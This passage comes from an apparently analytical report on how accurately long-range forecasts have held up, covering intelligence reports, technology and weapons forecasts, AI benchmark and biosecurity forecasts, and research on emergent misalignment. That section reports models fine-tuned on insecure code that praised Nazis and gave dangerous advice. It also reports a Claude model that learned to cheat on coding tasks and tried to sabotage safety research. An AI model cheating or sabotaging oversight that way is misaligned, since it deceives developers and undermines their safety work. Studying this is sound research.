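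James Wirtz and Roger George reviewed the 2008 edition in *Assessing Futures Intelligence* (2022), three years before its target date, and found several biases in its analysis. They also complained that intelligence scholars and officials have spent little time working out why some long-range forecasts succeed, others fail, and some important developments go unnoticed.

Treverton, who was chairman when 2015 arrived, looked back at the edition written for that year and judged that the Council had done "pretty well" but had relied too much on straight-line projection. The Washington Times (2012) gives an example of such projection. After the boom of the late 1990s, the Council expected the world economy to return to the high growth of the 1960s and early 1970s. Treverton was judging his own office's work and described no scoring rule, but he found much the same fault as the outside critics.

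### Eight statements and two grading rules

Any count of hits and misses depends on how the grader treats hedged language. The table below applies two rules to eight statements about technology and disease. Under the literal rule, "will" and "likely" count as claims, but a statement is too vague if it says only that something could happen, appears only in an invented scenario, or doesn't specify what would prove it wrong. Under the generous rule, the grader assumes that the Council expected any development it mentioned.

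Pavgi quotes the first three statements. John Gannon, then the Council's chairman, made the fourth in a March 2001 speech about the world of 2015. The fifth comes from the pandemic passage of *Global Trends 2025* (2008), the sixth from the Washington Times's summary of the 2012 edition, and the last two from *Paradox of Progress* (2017).

| Year | The Council's statement | What happened | Literal rule | Generous rule |
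|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Reliance on computer networks makes US infrastructure "more attractive as targets" | Hackers attacked American networks repeatedly | Too vague | Right |
| 2000 | North Korea could have "a few to several" Taepo Dong-2 missiles deployed by 2005 | It had deployed none by late 2014 | Too vague | Wrong |
| 2000 | Iraq could develop a nuclear weapon by 2015 | It developed none | Too vague | Wrong |
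| 2001 | AIDS and tuberculosis are likely to cause most deaths in most developing countries | In 2015 they caused about 2.5 million of the world's 56 million deaths | Wrong | Wrong |
| 2008 | A new respiratory illness "could initiate a global pandemic" | Covid-19 did so in 2020 | Too vague | Right |
| 2012 | People will have cars that drive themselves by 2030 | Driverless taxis carry paying passengers in several cities | Too vague | Right |
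| 2017 | Disruption will become more common, with "robotic systems to target infrastructure from afar" | Russia and Ukraine have struck each other's energy plants with drones | Right | Right |
| 2017 | In one scenario, a pandemic in 2023 cuts travel and slows trade | Covid-19 did both, three years earlier | Too vague | Right |
| | **Total** | | **1 right, 1 wrong, 6 too vague** | **5 right, 3 wrong** |

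The same statements give the Council one success under the strict rule and five under the generous one. Small adjustments to the generous rule also change the score. A grader who insisted on the year 2023 would mark the last statement wrong, and one who thought "cars that drive themselves" meant cars that ordinary people own might wait until 2030 to decide. Together, these changes would leave three right, four wrong and one open. A more lenient grader might credit the missile forecast, because in 2017 North Korea tested other missiles that could reach the United States.

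Journalists picked several of these eight statements because they were striking, so the eight are not a fair sample of seven long reports, and their totals cannot provide a success rate for the series.

The word "could" is the biggest obstacle to scoring the reports. Horowitz and Tetlock note that readers may take it to mean anything from almost no chance to 50 percent or more. It appears in the statements about North Korea, Iraq and the respiratory illness, and one of those three things happened. On the Brier score, where lower is better, a reader would average 0.30 on the three statements by taking "could" to mean 5 percent, 0.22 by taking it to mean 33 percent, and 0.25 by taking it to mean 50 percent. Because the scores depend on how readers interpret "could", the Council can't use them to assess its own judgment.

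Reviewers can learn the most from the AIDS forecast, of the eight, because it was clear enough for them to see that it was badly wrong. They can ask why the experts failed to foresee the spread of cheap treatment, whereas a statement that an illness could cause a pandemic is too vague to raise a similar question.

### Judging scenarios by their use

Scenarios need a different test. If the five scenarios for 2040 are mutually exclusive, at least four will not happen, and the Council knew that when it wrote them. Counting those as errors would penalise the Council for considering more than one possibility.

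Evaluators can still score the set as a whole if the forecaster gives each scenario a probability, adds an entry for "none of these", and makes the total 100 percent. Horowitz and Tetlock warn that people who judge many scenarios separately often give probabilities that total closer to 200 percent, because detail makes each story seem more plausible. A simpler test is whether any scenario resembled what happened, but an author can pass it by writing vague scenarios or a great many of them.

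Supporters of scenarios prefer to judge them by whether they improved planning. This is reasonable, since a government may benefit from preparing for a pandemic that never comes. But there is little evidence, and the most prominent case is discouraging. Treverton writes that the edition looking ahead to 2020 described almost exactly what later happened with Covid-19, and adds, "Yet it came as a surprise". The Council returned to the danger in 2008, and for the 2012 edition it held a workshop on pandemics and the end of globalisation with the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. The warnings may have led to preparations that nobody has traced to them, but they did not prevent the surprise.

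The oil company Shell is the usual example of successful scenario planning. *Alternative Worlds*, in the Claremont Review of Books, notes that before the 1973 oil embargo, Shell's planners had written scenarios in which a similar embargo caused price shocks. But Shell is only one company, and it is remembered because its scenarios matched what happened. No published study appears to have compared plans that officials made after reading *Global Trends* with plans they made without it.

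*Can't stop thinking about tomorrow…* (2012), a reply to Horowitz and Tetlock on the politics blog Duck of Minerva, questions whether policymakers get much from such reports. The post doubts that slightly better accuracy would help them and warns that it could give them false confidence. Officials may also stop a forecast from coming true by acting on it. The post still favors keeping the reports because writing them forces analysts to state their assumptions. *Foresight Myths, Debunked* (2025), from the Berlin think tank GPPi, treats public reports of this kind as a means of communication that is not enough for planning.

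A developer could collect the missing evidence with fairly little effort. After reading a scenario, each team would write down one thing it intends to do differently, and a year later someone would check whether the team had done it.

### The end of the series

In August 2025 the Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, abolished the Strategic Futures Group, the part of the Council that wrote *Global Trends*, and rejected its draft of the next edition. Her office's *Fact Sheet* accused the group of neglecting its purpose and pushing a partisan agenda. It said the draft violated professional standards of analysis and conflicted with the president's national security priorities, but gave no examples. Gabbard had earlier removed the Council's acting chair and his deputy, Maria Langan-Riekhof, according to a spokesperson for her office. Langan-Riekhof had directed the group when it wrote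 the 2021 edition, and she later co-wrote the 2026 study that defined strategic technological surprise.

According to Straight Arrow News' *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent*, former officials told the New York Times that the draft's treatment of climate change had become an obstacle to the administration's support for fossil fuels. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, denied that the reports had ever pursued a political agenda and said that the country might now be less prepared for such threats. Both sides had political reasons for their positions, and outsiders would need to see the draft to judge between them. The draft's conflict with the president's priorities is not evidence of poor analysis, because a long-range forecast is supposed to include developments a government would rather not hear about.

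In *How Tulsi Gabbard Is Censoring the Future*, Paul Pillar, a former CIA analyst, defends the series partly by noting that earlier editions identified possibilities such as global pandemics and increased migration. Scoring the reports strictly as predictions would give the Council no credit for naming possibilities. Pillar's argument is stronger if the reports were meant to broaden the range of futures officials considered, though Covid-19 still surprised officials.

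A later administration could revive the reports, but it would need to assemble a new team and spend months gathering material. ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026) covers AI and quantum computing but deals mainly with the next year. The notice that ended *Global Trends* also told the agencies' research arm, which had sponsored Tetlock's forecasting tournament, to invest in near-term problems rather than long-term concepts.

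## Scoring technology forecasts and horizon scans

Researchers have graded several large sets of technology forecasts, and the share judged correct ranges from under 10 percent to nearly 90 percent. The results vary this widely even though technology forecasts should be easier to grade than forecasts about world politics, since graders can check whether a machine works by a given year. Much of the variation comes from who chose the forecasts and what counted as correct.

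### One book, two sets of grades

In 1967 the American futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which lists 100 technical innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, asked eight experts to rate each one separately on a five-point scale. A rating of 1 meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, and an item passed if its average was 2 or lower. About 45 percent passed. The experts rated the widespread use of computers in business well, and human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives very poorly.

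About 80 percent of the forecasts in computing and communications were right, while no other field did better than about 50 percent. Albright's explanation is that computers had already been getting steadily better and cheaper by 1967, so forecasters had a trend to follow.

Kahn and Wiener said they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the items on their first list. In *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, Muehlhauser (2016) concludes that they were hugely overconfident. He considers the objection that they never meant the list as predictions, since they wrote that the book did not try to predict any particular aspect of the future. But they would have accepted odds as high as five to one, or 83 percent, on a second list of "less likely" innovations, so they must have thought the items on the first list more likely than that.

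*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018), a study by the consulting firm the Tauri Group (later renamed BryceTech), graded the same book by a different rule. The firm's analysts extracted 769 forecasts from 16 of the old reports chosen by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. A forecast succeeded only if the event happened within 30 percent of the forecast's time span from the predicted date, so a ten-year forecast for 2000 had to come true between 1997 and 2003. Of the 32 forecasts from *The Year 2000* that the analysts could check, 12 (37.5 percent) succeeded. Technology forecasts from all the reports did about as well, with 47 successes out of 128. The analysts could check only one forecast from the 2000 edition of *Global Trends*, and it failed.

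The firm had developed this rule for the Pentagon. According to New Space Economy, its 2012 study covered 300 documents and verified 1,055 technology forecasts. In the journal version, *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) report that only the forecasting method and how far ahead the forecast looked had a significant effect on accuracy. Quantitative forecasts did best overall, but experts named the most events that eventually happened. Fye and colleagues conclude that experts are better at predicting whether something will happen and quantitative methods are better at predicting when. A developer could therefore ask experts which dangerous abilities are possible and use the trend in its own test results to decide how soon to test for them.

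These percentages depend heavily on which documents the forecasts come from. In the firm's earlier work, 14 percent of technology forecasts looking more than ten years ahead succeeded, compared with 37 percent of long-range technology forecasts in the 2018 analysis, which used the same 30 percent rule. The 2018 analysts left out more than 40 percent of the gradable forecasts because they ran out of time or could not find good enough evidence.

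The 2018 comparison of methods is even less reliable. Forecasts based on expert judgment succeeded only 16 percent of the time, but nearly all of them came from a single 1964 RAND study. One of them was that soldiers would have a lightweight rocket weapon by 1984, although the bazooka had been in service since 1942.

### Weapons for 2020

The most optimistic results come from *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018), by Kott and Perconti, two heads of research at the US Army Research Laboratory. They took 81 statements about the weapons of 2020 from work published in the 1990s, including a magazine article and a novel. Ten senior Army technologists graded the statements, giving partial credit to those that were partly true. A forecast counted as right if, in any country, the system had passed its tests, was on sale or was in use, even experimentally.

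The average grade was 0.76. Kott and Perconti also used two more generous measures, finding that 81 percent of the statements were at least half true and that 89 percent pointed to research that was still active and promising. Forecasts about sensors, communications and other information technology averaged 0.87, against 0.65 for guns, vehicles, armour and other physical technology. Albright found a similar pattern.

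In a 2025 paper for the NATO Defense College, *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?*, the same two researchers put accuracy at 76 percent or better, depending on the definition. That is slightly too high even by their own figures, because only 59 of the 81 statements (73 percent) were more than half true.

How they prepared the list matters more. They dropped statements that were too vague to grade and removed the caveats from the rest, so "X may be possible if research goes well" became "X will be available". They also combined forecasts from people who disagreed. One forecast was that an electromagnetic gun would operate on an aircraft, and another was that no such guns would be available on ground or air platforms. At most one could be right, and an Army planner reading both in 1999 would not have known which to believe.

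Kott argues that steady trends make such forecasting possible. In *The Future of War Technology Whispers to Us From the Past* (2019), he describes a measure of how much energy a weapon can direct at its target for its weight. From the bow to the tank, this measure doubled about every 60 years until the 1830s and about every 15 years since. But trends can mislead. Berkeley Lab describes a 2002 review that found many major studies had overestimated American energy use in 2000 because forecasters underestimated the importance of surprises.

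### Why the scores differ

Suppose someone predicts in 1990 a device for 2020, and it appears in 2005. Kott and Perconti would mark the forecast right because the device existed by 2020. Mullins would mark it wrong because the margin of error is 30 percent of the 30-year forecast, or 9 years, so the device had to appear between 2011 and 2029. If it appeared in 2026, the grades would be reversed. The early arrival is more dangerous for a developer, whose safety tests would come 15 years late, but Kott and Perconti would not count it as an error.

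How graders treat vague language can affect scores even more. Peter Diamandis, a business associate of the inventor Ray Kurzweil, credited him with 86 percent accuracy based on a list of predictions on Wikipedia. Only 4 of the 59 predictions on that list, or 7 percent, came true as written. By the same standard, the physicist Michio Kaku scores 3 percent and the business writer Patrick Dixon 10 percent. Kurzweil made many bold predictions, which are more likely to fail, but his successes were mostly cautious ones, such as the continued spread of cochlear implants.

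*The track record of futurists seems fine* (Karnofsky, 2022) rates three science fiction writers much more favorably. Karnofsky commissioned researchers to grade predictions from the writers' nonfiction, and he reports that Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke were right about half the time and Robert Heinlein about 35 percent of the time. These percentages exclude ambiguous predictions and near misses, though a strict grader would count near misses as misses.

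| Grader | Source of the forecasts | Vague statements | Timing | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | One list of 100 | Kept, and experts interpreted them | By 2000 | About 45% |
| Mullins, technology only | Reports a funder chose | Mostly kept and interpreted | Within 30% of the time ahead | 37% |
| Kott and Perconti | Five works the researchers chose | Dropped, and caveats removed | By 2020, however early | 76% |
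| Strict count of Kurzweil | A list on Wikipedia | Left ungraded | By the stated date | 7% |

These percentages don't show how skilled the forecasters were, because nobody knows how well a simple method would have done on the same questions. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for a large study of varied long-range forecasts that avoided such problems and found none. Forecasters had rarely given probabilities, and most had little reason to expect anyone to check their forecasts.

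A smaller study that Kott and Perconti cite allows a rough comparison with chance. In 1981, forecasters predicted that nine of 18 possible developments in mental health care would happen within 30 years and that the other nine would not. They were right about 13. Someone tossing a coin for each development would do at least that well about 5 percent of the time, so the result was probably more than luck, though a well-informed person might have found some of the 18 easy to predict.

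All these results, like the Canadian intelligence analysts' scores, leave out whatever nobody forecast, which Kott and Perconti call perhaps their most profound limitation.

### Optimism in military procurement

Forecasters who want money for a project have a reason to promise too much. In *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* (Texas National Security Review, 2026), Lin argues that the American military has repeatedly expected too much of new weapons in the short run. He blames the ordinary tendency to underestimate how long projects take, a "can-do" military culture, and competition for budgets, which encourages programme managers to exaggerate.

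In 1966 the Secretary of the Army told Congress that engineers had solved all the major problems of a planned missile defence system. A later version began operating at a single site in 1975, and the government closed it within months because of its cost and doubts that it could stop a large attack. The Navy spent about $500 million over 15 years on a rail gun, which fires projectiles with electricity instead of explosives. It cancelled the programme in 2021, after problems including barrels that wore out too quickly and ships that could not supply enough power.

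Lin chose his cases to illustrate optimism, so they don't show how common it is. Fye and colleagues found that forecasters were as likely to predict an event too late as too early. This may not contradict Lin, because analysts can measure an error in timing only if the event happens. A forecast of a rail gun that never enters service would count as failed and then drop out of the comparison of early and late dates. The missile defence site, however, would pass Kott and Perconti's test, because it was briefly in operation.

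### Grading horizon scans

A horizon scan usually produces a list of issues with few dates or probabilities, so graders need a different approach. Since 2009 the ecologist William Sutherland has led an annual scan of little-known issues that could affect conservation. Experts propose candidates, score them privately, discuss them and score them again. The 15 highest-scoring issues go on the published list.

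In 2019 Sutherland and his colleagues reviewed the first 15 issues, using scientific papers, news coverage and the views of conservation organisations. Five issues, including microplastic pollution and synthetic meat, had become widely important. Six had moderate effects, one had small effects and three had not emerged. These results are encouraging, but the reviewers were partly assessing their own work, and many scientific topics attract more papers over ten years regardless. A stronger test would also follow the candidates that the experts had rejected, because the scoring would have added nothing if those became important just as often.

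Health services scan for new drugs and devices to prepare for their arrival. In 2004 Sue Simpson and colleagues evaluated Britain's National Horizon Scanning Centre as doctors evaluate a diagnostic test. They compared its predictions with what experts thought three to five years later about which technologies had had a significant impact. The centre had flagged 71 percent of the significant technologies and 27 percent of the others. In signal detection terms, that is a d′ of about 1.2, compared with 1.8 for the two invented warning offices.

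Only 14 percent of the technologies the centre flagged turned out to be significant, compared with Kott and Perconti's 76 percent. However, the figures imply that only about 6 percent of all the technologies were significant, so the flagged ones were more than twice as likely to be significant as the technologies overall. Simpson and her colleagues also counted the misses, which the technology studies did not. Because so few technologies were significant, the true detection rate could plausibly have been anywhere from 36 to 92 percent. Some of the false alarms may have been warnings that worked, because they helped the health service control a technology's spread.

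The evidence on general government scanning is mostly opinion. In 2005 the British government commissioned the Institute for the Future, a research group in California, to produce Delta Scan, a survey of how science and technology might develop over 50 years, using interviews, workshops and a final synthesis. The National Academies' *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) compares Delta Scan with two other forecasting systems and describes its results as insightful but "not particularly surprising". Most topics were well-understood technologies, and the reviewing committee wanted more attention to unlikely events, indirect effects and signposts. The committee did not grade the survey against later events, most of which were still decades away. The National Academies also warn that forecasters who rely only on historical data will overemphasise gradual change and remain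 vulnerable to surprise. The trends that made computers predictable are therefore less useful for finding a danger that has no precedent.

### Predicting the device and predicting the harm

The technology studies measure whether a device came to exist, and some also measure when, but none measures whether forecasters foresaw the harm it would do. Kott and Perconti ignored whether anyone had used a weapon successfully in battle, because that depends on politics and war as well as technology. They also excluded nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, so their 76 percent figure does not cover some of the hazards that most worry AI developers.

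Mullins separates a forecast that flying cars would exist by 2010, which came true, from a forecast that they would be commonplace, which did not. Most large-scale harm from flying cars would require them to be commonplace. In the payments case, a forecast made ten years ago that AI agents would pay people's bills by 2026 would have been scored as fully correct, even if the forecaster had never imagined millions of agents moving their owners' savings in the same minute.

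Harm can also come from a technology already in use. Plastic had been in use for decades before Sutherland's experts listed microplastics, so a forecast of new devices would have missed the problem. Their review comes closer to measuring foresight about harm because they assessed each issue's effects, though it mixes dangers with opportunities such as synthetic meat. Simpson and her colleagues measured impact on the health service, which a very good drug can have as easily as a dangerous one.

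Even an accurate forecast of whether a technology will work is a poor guide to how likely it is to cause harm. Suppose a new kind of agent has a 76 percent chance of working by 2030. If it works, it has a 50 percent chance of coming into wide use, and if it does, a 10 percent chance of causing a serious payments failure. The chance of a failure by this route is 0.76 × 0.50 × 0.10, or about 4 percent. A developer should record the three probabilities separately in its hazard log. Then, if the agents spread sooner than expected but payments keep running, it can correct the second estimate without assuming the third was wrong.

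## Scoring forecasts of AI progress and AI harm

Many forecasts about AI can be checked within a year or two, so researchers have already scored several sets of them. One set comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared. Roughly half of its 169 participants were experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and disease. The rest were superforecasters, people who had been unusually accurate in earlier forecasting contests. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, a review by the Forecasting Research Institute, which organised the tournament, reports the probabilities that participants had assigned to advances AI later made.

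| What AI achieved by mid-2025 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| A gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

These probabilities give average Brier scores of about 0.82 for the superforecasters and 0.58 for the experts, both far worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50 percent to every question. Rapid progress in language models caused all four results, so they are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones.

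The participants were not cautious about technology in general. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals did no better than if they had simply predicted that the current trend would continue, or even that nothing would change. These simple predictions had an advantage because many questions concerned slow trends or rare events that did not happen. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, but no more accurate than predicting that the trend would continue.

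The review also found almost no correlation between forecasters' accuracy on these questions and their beliefs about catastrophic risks by 2100. A safety team therefore cannot settle an argument about a long-term risk by checking who has forecast benchmark results more accurately.

### From the Olympiad to the Riemann hypothesis

The institute now surveys a standing panel of experts and superforecasters, and *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports their forecasts from April and May of that year. The survey defined artificial general intelligence as a commercial system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median participant gave an 80 percent chance that it would arrive before 2100. Assuming it does, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster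 in 2047.

Nobody can score those dates yet, but AI nearly reached the median forecast on a short-range question in the same survey while the survey was still open. The question used a measure from the evaluation group METR, which is the length of software tasks that an AI can complete 80 percent of the time. Length is the number of hours a human expert would need. The best model scored 1.5 hours when the survey began, and the median expert forecast 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model, which scored 3.1 hours.

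In 2025 the panel had also estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics, each of which carries a million-dollar prize. Its experts put the chance at 20 percent by 2030 and 60 percent by 2040, Bazir reports in *LEAP Experts Forecast 18% of Work Hours AI-Assisted by 2030*. In September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem about the flow of fluids. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with the company's model Claude. Independent mathematicians confirmed the next day that computers had verified every step, Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz (2026)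 quotes a comment by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky that a week before the announcement, forecasters still expected a proof around 2035.

An event with a 20 percent chance should happen one time in five, so the prize problems alone do not prove the panel wrong. They are stronger evidence against the panel when combined with the Olympiad and the benchmarks, because all of these forecasts about mathematics erred in the same direction. A question's wording can hide such an error. On the forecasting website Metaculus, 17 people who answered *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) gave a median date of December 2035. That question requires an AI to work independently and a mathematics journal to publish the result. Alpöge guided Claude, so his proof would not count, and someone who watched only that question would have missed the event.

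Progress in mathematics may be a limited guide to when general intelligence will arrive. Mathematical proofs and computer programs can be checked automatically, which makes them unusually good training material, but most office work cannot be checked this way. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) scores ten forecasts that its author made in January for the coming year. By August, mathematics was well ahead of the forecasts, but logistics was only roughly on track. No AI had come close to organising a wedding for 100 guests, which the author had given a 20 percent chance. Across all categories, the author judged that milestones were arriving 30 to 50 percent faster than expected.

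### Forecasts that were too fast

*AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes AI taking over programming and then becoming superintelligent, all in 2027. It included numbers that could be checked, and the project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. The scenario forecast that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, would rise from 72 to 85 percent by the middle of 2025, but it reached 74.5 percent. OpenAI's revenue slightly exceeded the forecast.

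*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the team's second grading, raises the estimate to between 70 and 90 percent. Some of the increase may come from the team's decision to drop the mid-2025 benchmark predictions. The update also records a clear miss. The scenario predicted that China's government would merge the country's AI projects by mid-2026, but it apparently had not. The team is grading itself, but it publishes the individual predictions and admits in both gradings that they were too fast.

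Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares what 421 survey respondents predicted for the end of 2025 with what happened. Their median answers were too high on some questions and too low on others. Most respondents worked in AI or had studied it, many were early in their careers, and half expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030.

| Forecast for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result | Forecasters expected |
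|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (cybersecurity contest tasks) | 62% | 82% | Too little |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 60% | 72.6% | Too little |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% | About right |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% | Too much |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Too little |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% | Too much |

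Some participants who forecast Cybench scores did not extrapolate the existing trend, arguing that the tasks were hard. Others thought companies would avoid reporting high scores that made their models look dangerous.

Commentators who publish bold yearly predictions also tend to expect events too early. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the industry, has graded 69 of its own forecasts as 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses, most of them due to timing. In 2018 it predicted that access to Asian chip makers would become an explicit part of the US-China trade war. It marked this as a miss a year later, but by 2022 chips were central to American export controls.

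General panels have mostly underestimated how quickly test scores would rise, while people who already expected very rapid progress have been roughly right or have somewhat overestimated the rise. For a developer preparing safeguards, expecting progress too soon is the less harmful mistake. If progress runs at 75 percent of the expected speed, a danger expected in 12 months arrives in 16, and the safeguards are ready four months before they are needed.

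### Virologists, novices and the step to harm

Forecasts of harm are scarcer. The 421 forecasters answered some questions about the risk levels that OpenAI assigns to its models. They gave a 30 percent chance that the level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks would rise from medium to high during 2025, and it did. They also thought it more likely than not that the levels for cybersecurity and model autonomy would rise from low to medium, and both did. Nobody could grade their forecast about persuasion because OpenAI removed that category. However, these were all forecasts of OpenAI's judgment about danger, and it could raise a risk level without anyone having been harmed.

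*Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, a 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top forecasters to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3 percent for 2028, rising to 1.5 percent if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers fixing laboratory experiments that have gone wrong. Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but the study reports that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. *AIs are expert-level at many virology skills* reports that o3 scored 43.8 percent on the test, while expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1 percent on questions in their own specialities.

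The experts had in effect named a signpost and said how much it should raise their estimate of the risk, and AI passed it about five years earlier than they expected. By their own reasoning, the risk was already five times their baseline. They also thought safeguards could undo most of such an increase. In a scenario where AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, their median estimate fell from 1.25 to 0.4 percent if AI companies blocked attempts to evade their models' restrictions and DNA suppliers had to screen customers and orders.

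Experts have also overestimated AI in biology, when they forecast what people would do with it in the laboratory. The nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. It randomly assigned some to use only the internet and others to use language models as well, including some models with their biological safeguards removed. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the result.

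| Novices who completed all three tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| **Actual result** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** |

The percentages imply that five people succeeded without AI and four with it. These numbers are too small to rule out a modest benefit, but the median forecast implied about 21 successes with AI. The virologists, who knew the laboratory work best, made the least accurate forecasts, though there were only 17 of them.

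The two biological results are consistent if AI can answer questions about an experiment more easily than it can guide a beginner through one. Both concern models from 2025, so they are weak evidence of how much a newer model might help. After learning the result of the novice study, the forecasters predicted that 7 percent of novices with AI would succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11 percent in a 2030 repeat. They lowered their median estimate of the probability of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 only from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. Researchers can score the forecasts about novices, but one year without an outbreak would be consistent with either estimate.

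### Emergent misalignment

Some hazards come from a model's own behaviour, and researchers have little to extrapolate from when forecasting them. In February 2025 a team including Owain Evans, director of the nonprofit TruthfulAI, reported a result it called emergent misalignment. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, the peer-reviewed version by Betley, Warncke and colleagues, appeared in January 2026.

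Betley and colleagues took GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's stronger models, and trained it further on examples in which a user asks for code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw without mentioning it. The model then behaved badly on subjects unrelated to code. It sometimes praised Nazis, and it advised a user who felt bored to take a large dose of sleeping pills. The same training with secure code did not have this effect, and the effect mostly disappeared when the user in the examples had asked for flawed code, for instance to teach a security class. The flaws alone therefore do not explain the change, and the deception seems to matter. The model usually still refused openly harmful requests, unlike models trained to comply with them.

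Evans offers a tentative explanation in 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*. A model learns from human writing what kinds of characters exist, and an assistant that is malicious only when writing Python would be a very odd character. Training on sneaky code may therefore push the model towards a character that is bad in general.

Before publishing the emergent misalignment paper, the team showed researchers a long list of possible experimental results, including the real ones, and asked how surprising each would be. According to the announcement quoted in Boing Boing's *Emergent misalignment* (2025), the researchers found the real results highly surprising, especially the praise of Hitler and the hostility to humans. This design guards against hindsight bias, which appeared as soon as the paper was published. *On Emergent Misalignment*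 collects replies from people who thought the outcome was obvious, and Evans answered one by citing the survey.

The survey was small. It also collected ratings of surprise rather than probabilities, so nobody can calculate a Brier score from them. A fuller test would also check whether real results surprised the researchers less than results the team had made up.

Later work made the finding more worrying and more complicated. Anthropic trained a Claude model much as it normally would, on programming tasks that the model could cheat on. As the model learned to cheat, it developed other bad behaviours and tried to sabotage safety research when the company used it on real code. But *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that the effect is more brittle than earlier work implied. A few good examples seemed to cure a misaligned model almost at once, but the researchers then found that the cure depended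 largely on the length of the responses. Even people who know about emergent misalignment have trouble predicting when it will appear and how long it will last.

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have collected and scored experts' probability forecasts for a range of safety findings or AI incidents. The trial with novices comes closest, but it covers a single experiment.

### Signposts when progress is fast

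A developer that bases signposts on expert timelines may choose thresholds that a model has already crossed, as happened with the virology test. The simplest precaution is to run the best available model on the test the same day the developer writes the signpost.

The threshold also has to leave time to respond. If a developer needs L months to build safeguards, and an ability doubles every D months, it must start when the ability reaches

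trigger level = dangerous level / 2^(L/D).

Suppose the payments team thinks its agents will become dangerous once they can handle 16-hour financial tasks without supervision, and that safeguards would take eight months to put in place. If the length of task agents can handle doubles every eight months, the team should start work on safeguards when agents reach 8-hour tasks. If it doubles every four months, the team should start at 4-hour tasks, because a signpost set at 8 hours would leave only four months. Forecasters have been wrong about speed often enough that the team should calculate the trigger from the fastest doubling time it considers plausible and accept some false alarms.

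The developer can spend less on those alarms by taking only a modest action at the early signpost. A high score on a written virology test would be a reason to run a trial with novices, and only a worrying result from that trial would trigger the expensive safeguards. The trial with novices took eight weeks, however, so the developer would have to add that time to L.

This approach works only for an ability that somebody already measures. Emergent misalignment had no earlier trend, and a team that tested its model only on code would have missed it. A developer could instead ask its model the same broad set of questions after every round of training, however narrow. Beforehand, each researcher would write down the probability that the model's behaviour will change on subjects the training did not cover. Developers train models often, so within a year a developer could score dozens of these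 forecasts and learn whether its staff can predict such effects.

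## Standing contrarian units in the United States and Israel

Members of a standing contrarian unit challenge the prevailing view as their regular job, whereas a premortem or an assumptions check happens only when somebody decides to hold one. Israel created such a unit after the surprise attack of October 1973. American officials discussed the idea for more than a year after the same war and then dropped it. The CIA set up its Red Cell two days after the September 2001 attacks on New York and Washington.

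### The American proposal of 1974

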